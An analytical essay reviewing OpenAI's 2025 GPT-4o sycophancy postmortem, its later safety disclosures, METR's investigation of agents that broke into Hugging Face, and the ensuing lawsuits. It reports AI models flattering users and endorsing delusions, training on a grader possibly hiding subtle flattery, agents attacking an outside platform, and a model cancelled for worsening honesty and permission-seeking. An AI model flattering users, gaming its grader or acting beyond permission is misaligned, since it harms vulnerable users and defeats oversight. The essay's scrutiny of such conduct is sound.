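OpenAI published the postmortem a week after it finished the rollout and called its explanation of the training an "early assessment". The early timing is a fair excuse for uncertainty about causes, which can take weeks of experiments to establish, but it does little to explain the other gaps. OpenAI knew what the trial had measured before it launched the update, and Altman had criticized the earlier update five days before the postmortem appeared.

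The problem with the restored version therefore has the strongest support. It rests on Altman's public statements and OpenAI's release notes, so it would stand even if every anonymous source had misremembered. The omission about return visits is also hard to explain by haste, although the evidence for it depends on the four employees' accounts. Only the dispute over the Slack channel depends on facts that outsiders cannot check.

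Even if OpenAI wrote its account in a hurry, it could have added a sentence about the March version at any time in the following nineteen months, but it does not appear to have done so.

### The facts OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI has never published several basic facts about the launch:

- the update's evaluation scores, and the scores it needed to pass
- the size, length and results of the A/B test
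- the name or position of whoever approved the launch
- an estimate of how many people the update harmed
- any record of direct notice to the people who had used it

Georgetown Law raised most of these issues in July 2025, in six groups of open questions. As of December 2026, none of the six groups has a full public answer.

| Subject | What Georgetown Law asked | What has emerged |
|---|---|---|
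| Knowledge of risks | What did OpenAI know about sycophancy before April 25? | The emails in March, and staff discussions of uncertain date |
| Accountability | How did OpenAI approve the update, and who authorized it? | An outline of the process; Turley oversaw the update, but the approver is unknown |
| Metrics | How did the update score, and what was the threshold? | No scores or thresholds; the *Times* reported the importance of return visits |
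| Corrective actions | What exactly changed after the rollback, and which tests confirmed that it worked? | General descriptions in the two posts |
| Internal reports | Which documents recorded overly agreeable behavior, and how did OpenAI respond? | Three employees' description of a Slack channel, but no documents |
| Notice | How did OpenAI tell users what kind of answers they had received? | Two posts and a release note |

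The *Times* found out the most about what OpenAI knew, but it could not answer the questions that require documents. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general have since subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy.

OpenAI probably had no estimate of harm to publish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that its investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. But OpenAI could have disclosed that it was not searching for these signs and did not know how many people had been at risk. That would have been more informative than silence, and it would have exposed another weakness to fix.

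OpenAI did not publish the scores and trial results it had used to decide whether to release the update. It may have wanted to protect commercial secrets, since exact figures might help a competitor, but rounded figures would reveal little. Suppose, as an invented example, OpenAI had written that 1% of users tried the update for a week and preferred its answers 54% of the time. Outsiders could then have judged whether the result was strong enough to outweigh the testers' concerns.

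OpenAI disclosed even less in its release note, which mentioned only "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)" and linked to the two posts. Someone who had quit a job or stopped taking medication after talking to ChatGPT would have had to find that note and follow the second link to learn that the company saw a risk to mental health. OpenAI could have shown a short message inside ChatGPT to everyone who had used GPT-4o between April 24 and April 29, without reading anyone's conversations.

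## Whether OpenAI made the changes it promised

OpenAI made seven commitments in the postmortem. By December 2026 it had visibly kept two and partly kept three, and outsiders cannot check the other two. OpenAI has not clearly broken any of them, but several are worded so loosely that they would be hard to break.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, which accompanied the model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on August 7, 2025.

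| What OpenAI promised | Public evidence up to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy evaluations before release | Scores for GPT-5 on fixed prompts and in early live trials | Kept, at least for GPT-5 |
| Behavior problems can block a launch | One model canceled in September 2026; no known thresholds | Partly kept |
| An opt-in alpha phase "in some cases" | No known list of launches that had one | Impossible to check |
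| More weight on hands-on testing | No known account of testers overruling good scores | Impossible to check |
| Better offline evaluations and A/B tests | Live trials that measure sycophancy; new tests for emotional reliance and mental health | Kept |
| Wider tests of adherence to the Model Spec | Scores for some of its rules, including the one on sycophancy | Partly kept |
| Fuller release notes, with known limitations | Much more detail than in April 2025, but little explanation of limitations | Partly kept |

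OpenAI promised an alpha phase only in some cases, so a launch without one doesn't break that promise. The promise to give hands-on testing more weight is also hard to check, because it matters only when testers and scores disagree, and outsiders learn of a disagreement only if someone at the company reveals it. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of testers' objections and its responses without revealing anything about how it trains its models. For example, it could report that testers objected to 6 of 20 candidate updates and that it withheld 4 of those 6.

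OpenAI had made a related promise in its first post, on April 29, to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". To check whether it has done so, outsiders would need to know how the company measures satisfaction over months and how much weight that measure has in training.

### Release notes and the Model Spec

OpenAI's release notes have improved since the single paragraph that accompanied the April 25 update. In May 2025, the company listed even a small adjustment to GPT-4o's image-creation instructions. When it updated GPT-5 that October, it published 13 safety scores for the old and new versions in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

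OpenAI published the scores on October 27, 24 days after the update went live. On a set of 4,000 factual questions, the share the model got wrong rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI didn't comment on the increase. In the postmortem, it had promised to explain known limitations "so users can understand the good and the bad", and a table in a technical document only partly does that.

OpenAI's announcements of newer models are longer still. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, about two cheaper models in the company's next generation, has sections on factuality, collaboration style and alignment, but no heading about limitations.

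OpenAI's record on the Model Spec is mixed because it has published scores for only some of the document's many rules. The GPT-5 system card covers sycophancy, deception, hallucination and whether the model obeys the right instruction when a developer and a user disagree. OpenAI already had extensive tests for such conflicting instructions in April 2025. The sycophancy scores were new, and they cover the rule that the April 25 update had broken.

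The rule against sycophancy also needs good examples of the hard cases, in which kindness and candor conflict. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in late October 2026, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the new version as similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they do little to show what a model should do when the choice is difficult. A test built from such examples would also reveal little about how a model handles difficult choices. Nearly any model would refuse to praise a plan to stop taking insulin, but the same model might still overpraise a mediocre novel by someone who has just lost a job.

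### The first sycophancy scores

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was probably the first person to test the restored model publicly. Posting as sjadler on May 8, 2025, six days after the postmortem, he asked whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed now" and linked to tests he had run. Gwern's *'GPT-4 nonfiction' directory*, a bibliography of writing about language models, gives the subtitle of the full article, in which Adler called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave".

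That conclusion is pessimistic, but "weird" could describe a model that still flatters, now disagrees too much, or does both, so it is weak evidence about whether the rollback reduced sycophancy. Adler's tests do show that one outsider could examine the product within about a week of the rollback. OpenAI had run no such test before launching the April 25 update.

OpenAI published its own figures three months later, eight days after Georgetown Law asked how the April update had scored and what score it had needed.

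| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Sycophancy in early live trials, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | Baseline |
| gpt-5-main, which answers most questions | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users |
| gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length first | 0.040 | Not reported |

OpenAI based the offline score on a fixed set of messages that resembled ordinary use and could draw out a bad response. It took the live figures, which it called preliminary, from a random sample of the models' replies during early A/B tests.

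In April, OpenAI's A/B tests could show that users liked an update but not whether it was flattering them. By August, the company had fixed this by checking the replies in its live tests for sycophancy as well as recording how users reacted.

On the fixed messages, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, close to the drop in live trials. The similar drops are some evidence that the improvement extended beyond the prompts OpenAI had chosen.

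It is still hard to tell how much sycophancy remained. OpenAI did not explain what a score of 0.145 means, so we can't assume that 14.5% of replies were sycophantic. It also reported the live results only as percentage changes. If, hypothetically, 5% of GPT-4o's replies had been sycophantic, a 69% drop would leave about 1.6%, or about 1.6 million in every hundred million replies.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, the version it had kept after the rollback, so the figures do not measure how sycophantic the withdrawn update was. They suggest, though, that the restored version could still have been made considerably less sycophantic.

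OpenAI could probably still produce the missing score. In October it ran its new mental health and emotional reliance tests on the August version of GPT-5, which launched before those tests existed. It could likewise run its sycophancy test on the April 25 update if it has kept a copy. A score of 0.16 would mean that the update was only slightly worse than the model that replaced it, while 0.45 would support OpenAI's account of a sudden failure that the rollback mostly corrected.

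### When the test is also the reward

OpenAI reduced GPT-5's sycophancy by rating the model's answers for sycophancy and using the ratings as a reward signal in training. This went further than the postmortem had promised, and it probably helped more than another change to the system prompt would have. But if OpenAI used the same or a similar grader to measure the result, its figures may overstate the improvement.

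A grader misses some kinds of flattery. Training then discourages what it catches and leaves the rest alone, or even encourages it if users reward it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model flatters the user in 30 of every 100 test conversations. In 20 of these the flattery is obvious and in 10 it is subtle. The grader catches 90% of the obvious cases and 20% of the subtle ones, so it counts

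0.9 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 20.

After training, there are 2 obvious cases and 18 subtle ones. The grader now counts

0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.4.

Measured sycophancy has fallen by 73%, about as much as OpenAI reported, but the actual number of flattering replies has fallen by only a third, from 30 to 20. Testing on new conversations would not reveal the problem, because the grader would miss the same kinds of subtle cases. Adler's warning about this risk appeared in Fortune (2025) the day before OpenAI published the postmortem.

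The example shows what could have happened, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Even in the example, the new model is better than the old one, and obvious flattery that encourages delusions, as seen in April, may well be the most dangerous kind. OpenAI did not say whether the grader used in training also produced the published scores.

OpenAI did better with the automated hallucination grader in the same system card, because it also had people assess the claims independently. The grader and the people agreed 75% of the time, and when OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people had. The company reported no comparable check of its sycophancy grader. It could have asked people to rate a few hundred answers without knowing which model had written each one.

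The measured improvement in hallucination also depended heavily on the test. On prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, gpt-5-main's rate of false claims was 26% lower than GPT-4o's. On the separate set of factual questions, it was only about 10% lower (0.47 against 0.52). Sycophancy results might differ similarly on a second test with a different design.

### What outsiders found

Outside tests broadly support the claim that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, though they mostly measured how the models handled mental health problems, not sycophancy. In October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the user's condition. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology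 also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. That lab had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study, but the Common Sense Media and Stanford comparison is a second source for the finding.

Both groups found weaknesses. Vasan said the model missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, and the MIT lab found that it still responded poorly when people felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. Long conversations matter here because many of the people in the *Times* investigation had talked to ChatGPT for hours a day, and a model that answers each message acceptably can still go along with a delusion a little further every time.

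In a study presented at a 2026 conference on language AI, researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University found a related problem when they repeatedly contradicted chatbots that had given correct answers. A model would at first reject an obvious falsehood, such as the Earth being flat, but "you push a few turns and the models change", as Tianyu Jiang, one of the researchers, said in TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026). The University of Cincinnati added that AI companies had made substantial changes since the study, so the finding may not apply to current models. It is still a good reason to test over several turns. OpenAI described its offline sycophancy test as a fixed set of messages. Such a set can include scripted objections, but it cannot adapt to the model's last answer as a determined user would.

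Opinions about more recent versions of ChatGPT are divided. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* ("glaze" is slang for praise excessively) relays users' complaints that the sycophancy is as bad as ever. The reporter tried five ways of getting ChatGPT to flatter and agree, and came to a different conclusion. Five tests by one person are too few to establish how often ChatGPT is sycophantic, but complaints don't measure this any better, since people rarely post about ordinary, candid answers.

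In October 2026, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). This verdict was much harsher than the 2025 comparison, but the two are compatible. OpenAI's published figures from 2025 only compare the model with the earlier one, and a model can be safer than its predecessor without being safe enough for teenagers.

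### GPT-4o's return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. They found the new model colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI let paying users go back to GPT-4o.

By then OpenAI had published a sycophancy score for GPT-4o nearly three times as high as gpt-5-main's. In August it brought GPT-4o back because customers wanted it, and unlike in April, it could not claim ignorance of the model's sycophancy. A commenter in a forum thread started by Newgas compared OpenAI to the cigarette company Philip Morris, saying that OpenAI had noticed its product addicted and hurt people, cut off the supply, and then "unfortunately caved" when the addicts objected.

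The comparison is unfair in one respect, because GPT-4o was also useful and most of its users came to no harm. OpenAI's decision is also defensible because GPT-4o was no longer the default, so it reached only people who had chosen it, and because abrupt withdrawal could hurt people who had grown attached to it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate comes from conversations after GPT-5's release, so it is not specific to GPT-4o users.

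Making GPT-4o optional was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the people most likely to choose it were those who missed it, and they probably included a large share of those who depended on it. OpenAI could have restored it with an end date and a notice in the menu that it was more prone to flattery. The end date would have given attached users time to adjust, and the notice would have told everyone else what the test had found.

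In the postmortem, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over a model's behavior, but that commitment applies to new releases and does not clearly cover bringing back an old model like GPT-4o. Still, the decision to bring it back shows that a poor sycophancy score did not by itself keep a model out of ChatGPT when enough people asked for it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about six months after restoring it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported internal concern about harm. If that was the reason, OpenAI eventually put caution ahead of a loyal group of paying customers. It may have had other reasons, such as the cost of maintaining an old model that fewer people used.

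### A safety update and a growth target

OpenAI's clearest safety improvement and its most explicit push for growth came in the same month, October 2025.

On October 3 the company updated ChatGPT's default model, with input from more than 170 mental health experts, to recognize distress better, respond with care and refer people to outside help. OpenAI said responses that fell short of its standards became 65–80% less frequent after the update. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable responses rose from 51% to 98%.

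Unacceptable responses on that set therefore fell by about 95%, and those on the mental health set described earlier fell by about 90%. Both figures are higher than the 65–80% OpenAI gave for its work as a whole, probably because progress on known failures tends to be faster than progress in general. The 65–80% range is therefore the better guide to what users gained.

The update fulfilled a more general promise in the postmortem, that personal advice would become a more meaningful part of OpenAI's safety work. But the addendum that reported these results gave no new sycophancy score. The mental health test covers agreement with a delusion, the most dangerous form of sycophancy, though it provides little evidence of whether the model would flatter a user with an ordinary bad business plan.

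By the middle of the month, Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again. He wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", an option OpenAI had promised in its first post in April. The company also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

A chatbot can be warmer without being more sycophantic. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers behind the *Science* study of flattering chatbots, told reporters that changing the tone while keeping the content the same had made no difference to the results, according to Fortune (2026). A friendly model that tells someone their business plan will fail is therefore less sycophantic than a cold one that endorses it. OpenAI could check whether this holds for its own personalities by publishing a sycophancy score for each, but the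 GPT-5 system card gives only one score per model.

Also in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in an announcement to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the announcement to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

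The April 25 update had done well on a similar measure, with its trial users returning more often. Small gains matter when the target is 5%. In the earlier example, a more flattering model brought back 51% of its users instead of 50%. That would raise daily users by 2%, which is two fifths of the target.

I think the memo is the strongest evidence that the pressures behind the April launch remained after it. Turley's diagnosis was that the safer model had failed to connect with people, and the most obvious remedy for that is to make it more pleasing. The memo does not show that OpenAI weakened a test or released a more sycophantic model. Growth targets are common, and OpenAI could have met this one by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate. But the promise to block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good" was written for exactly this situation, and knowing whether anyone had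 invoked it would have been most useful that autumn.

### Whether behavior has stopped a launch

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5 helps show what "blocking" means in practice. Gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two of the company's tests for disallowed content, covering threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be low in severity. The company launched the model and said it would follow up with improvements.

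By October, OpenAI had made visible but uneven progress. Between the August and October versions of the default model, the score for sexual exploitation improved from 0.785 to 0.910, while the score for threatening hate speech barely changed, from 0.780 to 0.791.

Since OpenAI already treated its safety evaluations as blocking, a decline was evidently not enough to stop a release, and a model presumably has to fall below some minimum. The same may apply to behavior. The October update gave more wrong answers on factual questions, and the postmortem names hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch. Releasing the update was probably right, since much safer answers to people in crisis matter more than a three-point rise in errors on one test. But without a published minimum, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI made a sensible compromise or broke its promise.

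OpenAI is known to have stopped only one release over behavior. It canceled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model got worse at honesty and at asking for permission. Deception is on the postmortem's list, so the cancellation is good evidence that behavior can now stop a launch, even one far more expensive than a routine GPT-4o update.

It is weaker evidence about sycophancy. A model that deceives its developers or acts without permission could cause serious damage when it works on its own, and OpenAI had just been through a summer of security incidents involving its models. An overly agreeable chatbot is less alarming to a company and may please its customers. A closer test of the 2025 promise would be an update that users preferred but OpenAI withheld because it flattered them. No such case is publicly known. OpenAI may never have had to withhold such an update, may have withheld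 one without announcing it, or may have released one anyway.

In November 2026 OpenAI described a more formal process in its post *Managing frontier AI risk*. Under this process, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. In April 2025 OpenAI had asked whether the testers' unease was strong enough to justify withholding the update. Now those who want to release a model have to show why it is safe, which is close to what Mowshowitz had proposed for cases where the testers objected.

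That same month, four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began assessing OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Both measures are aimed mainly at the most capable models. If the company requires a full safety case only for new frontier models, a minor revision like the April 25 update would still depend on the ordinary behavior checks promised in May 2025.

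## What outside investigators, courts and reporting laws add to a company's own account

OpenAI published the postmortem voluntarily, so it decided which facts to include, and nobody outside the company had the records to check them. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and not arranged independent verification. Since then, OpenAI has let outsiders investigate a different incident, and prosecutors and private plaintiffs have begun trying to force it to disclose its records publicly.

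### METR's investigation of the 2026 agent incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published its own report, as it had after the sycophancy episode, but this time it also brought in METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave the public a second account based on OpenAI's internal records.

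The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They reviewed about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning, but delegated much of the reading to AI. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators' most useful contribution may have been to test whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied a broader one of 1,196. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each. From this they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also checked the transcripts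 for reliability and found small falsified entries in about 7% of them.

Readers of the 2025 postmortem had no equivalent check. An investigator with access to OpenAI's full archive could have asked the company for every internal message about the April 25 update, then drawn 100 relevant messages at random from the archive and checked whether OpenAI had handed them over. If OpenAI had left out 3% of the relevant messages, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. Finding all 100 would therefore be fairly good evidence that little was missing. The investigator could also have used the same search to find out when the Slack channel about sycophancy was created.

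METR's report also gave the public an account of the incident from outside OpenAI. The investigators estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack, reconstructed the order of events, and offered an explanation of the agents' motives. They also stated which evidence they had not seen, which companies rarely do when describing their own mistakes.

### What METR could not see

OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, June 26 to July 13. This left out related behavior during training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had proposed. The questions did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked, how the behavior had arisen in training, or whether the planned corrections would help. The 2025 postmortem left roughly the same questions open.

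The investigators couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They also couldn't search the company's systems and had to ask for data instead. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of its scope and terms. As a safeguard, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

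The analysis also depended on OpenAI because the investigators had far too much material to read and gave much of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the model made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues warned that it made errors, might have misled them without their noticing, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

The investigators also acknowledged a pressure that affects anyone who needs a company's permission to investigate. They knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from letting outsiders in again, and wrote that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. Still, a company has some influence over an investigation if it can refuse the next one, even if it never threatens to.

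A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, and thought legislators should consider requiring it for sufficiently severe incidents. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI widened METR's access twice when the investigators asked, and the outcome was much better than OpenAI's report alone.

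METR wants later investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators in a full inquiry would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's corrections would address the causes. This could take weeks or months. For the April 25 update, they would have to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out one change each time. OpenAI has never reported such an experiment. An inquiry into the launch decision would be much quicker, because investigators would mainly read the trial results and the review documents.

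### The seven lawsuits of November 2025

A company can refuse an investigator who needs its permission, but a court can order the company to hand over records. On November 6, 2025, two groups of lawyers filed seven lawsuits in California against OpenAI and Altman. Four of the suits concerned people who had died by suicide, and the plaintiffs in the other three said ChatGPT had caused them serious psychological harm. One of the two groups, Tech Justice Law Project (2025), said in its announcement that OpenAI had released GPT-4o "despite internal warnings that the product was dangerously sycophantic".

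The announcement is about the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The lawyers allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to beat a Google product to market. OpenAI's postmortem disclosed that some testers thought the April 25 update felt off, but they were testing a different version almost a year later, so their unease does not confirm the allegation about 2024.

The April episode appears in at least two of the lawsuits. Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes both of OpenAI's posts. Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur with no history of mental illness, alleges that over three weeks in May 2025 ChatGPT convinced him he had invented a revolutionary kind of mathematics that could break encryption. He says he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and that it reassured him every time.

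Brooks's lawyers quote OpenAI's first post, which said GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but that sentence described an update that OpenAI had finished withdrawing before the conversations in May. The lawyers answer that the "purported rollback did not stop what happened to Allan". This is plausible if the restored March version was also sycophantic, as the evidence suggests. However, they would need to prove that from the March version's behavior, because OpenAI's admission was about the later update.

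They also quote the postmortem's explanation of the training, but make the training sound more deliberate than it was. They write that OpenAI "deliberately adjusted" its reward model to put user satisfaction first, and that this weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check. In the postmortem, OpenAI said it believed several changes together had weakened that signal, including some unrelated to user ratings. It did not say that it had set out to put satisfaction above safety.

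Elsewhere, the lawyers attribute to "OpenAI's own research" findings that match those of the *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, who were not working for OpenAI. The findings would look much worse for the company if a jury believed OpenAI had produced them itself. Mistakes like this are a good reason to treat a complaint as a list of claims to test. OpenAI can challenge those claims in court, and press releases are not written under oath.

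The second suit uses the posts less. Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., Amended Complaint* (2025) cites OpenAI's admission that the update was "noticeably more sycophantic" and again calls the rollback "purported". Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him he had discovered faster-than-light travel. He spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025. According to the complaint, a psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

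A diagnosis from a treating doctor is stronger evidence than a screenshot, but it does not show which version of the model contributed or what would have happened without the model. Irwin's conversations about physics began in April, so he may have used the April 25 update for a few days. He was first hospitalized about four weeks after the rollback.

### Evidence that only the lawsuits supplied

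The Brooks complaint also includes evidence from conversations that took place after OpenAI published its posts. An outside investigator, whom the lawyers identify in a footnote as Steven Adler, ran OpenAI's safety classifiers on one of Brooks's long conversations. The classifiers flagged 83% of more than 200 ChatGPT messages for excessive validation and about 86% for unwavering agreement.

These percentages come from a single conversation, and Adler noted that the rate varied between conversations. The classifiers can also make mistakes. But the conversation took place after OpenAI had said publicly that people were using a version with more balanced behavior. A user who kept the transcript could check that claim more directly than someone who had only the postmortem.

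Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff. After several automated replies, an employee answered that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". OpenAI made this admission privately, and the public learned of it from Brooks. However, the support agent was not reporting the results of an investigation and may have known little about the model.

Discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand the other's records, could reveal much more. Plaintiffs can ask for internal messages, test results and drafts of the postmortem, and can question employees under oath. The drafts could show whether OpenAI considered mentioning the March version's flattery and decided against it. OpenAI may be able to withhold documents prepared for its lawyers, but it can't keep an ordinary product decision secret by telling a lawyer about it afterward.

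### The states' subpoena and lawsuits

On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, acting for a coalition of 42 states, subpoenaed OpenAI for information about advertising, health data, the treatment of children and older people, and how the company keeps users engaged. The subpoena also covered model sycophancy, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Tech Times suggested that the states were testing whether a trained tendency to flatter users could amount to consumer deception.

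A subpoena is a demand for information, so it does not show whether OpenAI broke the law. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating and intended "to engage constructively" with the states. The investigators could now get answers to most of the questions Georgetown Law asked in 2025. The public might not see those answers until there is a lawsuit or settlement, if at all.

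Florida sued OpenAI separately the same month. The complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that GPT-4o had skewed toward overly supportive answers, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The Florida Attorney General describes sycophancy as a "feature" that OpenAI rolled out in 2025 to draw people into ever deeper conversations. That claim goes well beyond the quoted statement, in which OpenAI described a mistake. To prove it, Florida would need evidence of intent, such as a message showing that OpenAI's staff knew an update flattered people and wanted it to.

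On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but shared lawyers and long passages of text, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. They present sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement. Bernard and Hendrix's account of these allegations refers to the sycophancy of "some of OpenAI's models" but does not mention the April 25 update or the postmortem.

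The eight states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would make it change ChatGPT. Some also want restrictions on self-improving AI, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect. In the statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it also called for policies covering the whole industry and "not just one company". OpenAI's reply addresses the claims about children more than the claim about flattery.

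### Whether lawsuits teach companies to say less

Bernard and Hendrix reported that the eight states did cite a different set of admissions, OpenAI's own statements about the Hugging Face incident, and that Iowa brought a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI had published its account of that incident only weeks earlier. A lawyer advising another AI company could reasonably conclude that plaintiffs will soon quote a frank report in a complaint.

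The sycophancy suits suggest that extra detail does less legal harm than a company's lawyer might fear. Brooks's lawyers and Florida both quote the short post of April 29, and its single sentence about overly supportive answers was enough for them. The longer post added a technical explanation of the reward signals, but the lawyers could allege that the model was sycophantic without it. The passages about the update in the Brooks and Irwin suits do not mention OpenAI's most damaging admission, that it had overruled uneasy testers.

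Silence can also add to a company's legal costs if the records may come out later. As an invented example, suppose a company expects that admitting it ignored a warning will add $2 million to what it pays in lawsuits, while being caught hiding the warning would add $20 million. Hiding it is cheaper only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. The prospect of discovery can therefore encourage candor even as it makes admissions more expensive. This effect is weakest for failures that few employees know about and no user has noticed.

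OpenAI's behavior in 2026 gives some support to the optimistic view. It invited METR in when it was already facing many private suits, less than seven weeks after the states' subpoena. But Hugging Face also knew about the break-in, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the incident secret. The pessimistic view is hard to test because nobody can count the postmortems that companies decided not to write.

Litigation is also a slow and unreliable way to inform the public. Nineteen months after the update, much of what is known still comes from OpenAI and the *New York Times*. Judges can keep commercially sensitive documents sealed, and companies often settle before trial. A settlement can change a product and compensate people without a court deciding what happened. The states' child-safety claims against Meta, on which the OpenAI suits are partly modeled, led to a settlement in August 2026.

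### How evidence rules treat fixes and explanations

US evidence law is designed to avoid punishing companies for making a product safer after an accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs generally cannot use a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. They can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. California, where Brooks and Irwin sued, has a similar but narrower rule in section 1151 of its Evidence Code. The state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict product liability, in which plaintiffs do not have to prove negligence.

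Evidence rules protect a company's fixes more than its explanations. Many federal courts, though not all, have treated an investigation after an accident as separate from the repair it leads to, and have allowed the investigation's findings as evidence. A company also can't exclude its own public statement just because it was made outside court. OpenAI's promise to add sycophancy tests is the kind of material these rules are meant to protect, but its admission that it had no such tests is more likely to be allowed as evidence.

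The rules that protect fixes concern measures taken after the event that harmed the plaintiff, so the order of events weakens even that protection in Brooks's case. OpenAI withdrew the April 25 update and published its postmortem before his conversations in May, so his lawyers can argue that neither counts as a later measure. They could use both to show that OpenAI already knew sycophancy could endanger people's mental health when it left the March version in place. The August launch of GPT-5 came after his alleged injury and fits the rules much better.

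These rules govern what a jury may hear. They do not stop lawyers from quoting a postmortem in a complaint or demanding the records behind it, and they do not protect a company from bad publicity. A company therefore has a legal reason to publish fixes but avoid admissions, even though readers need an explanation of what went wrong to judge whether the fixes make sense.

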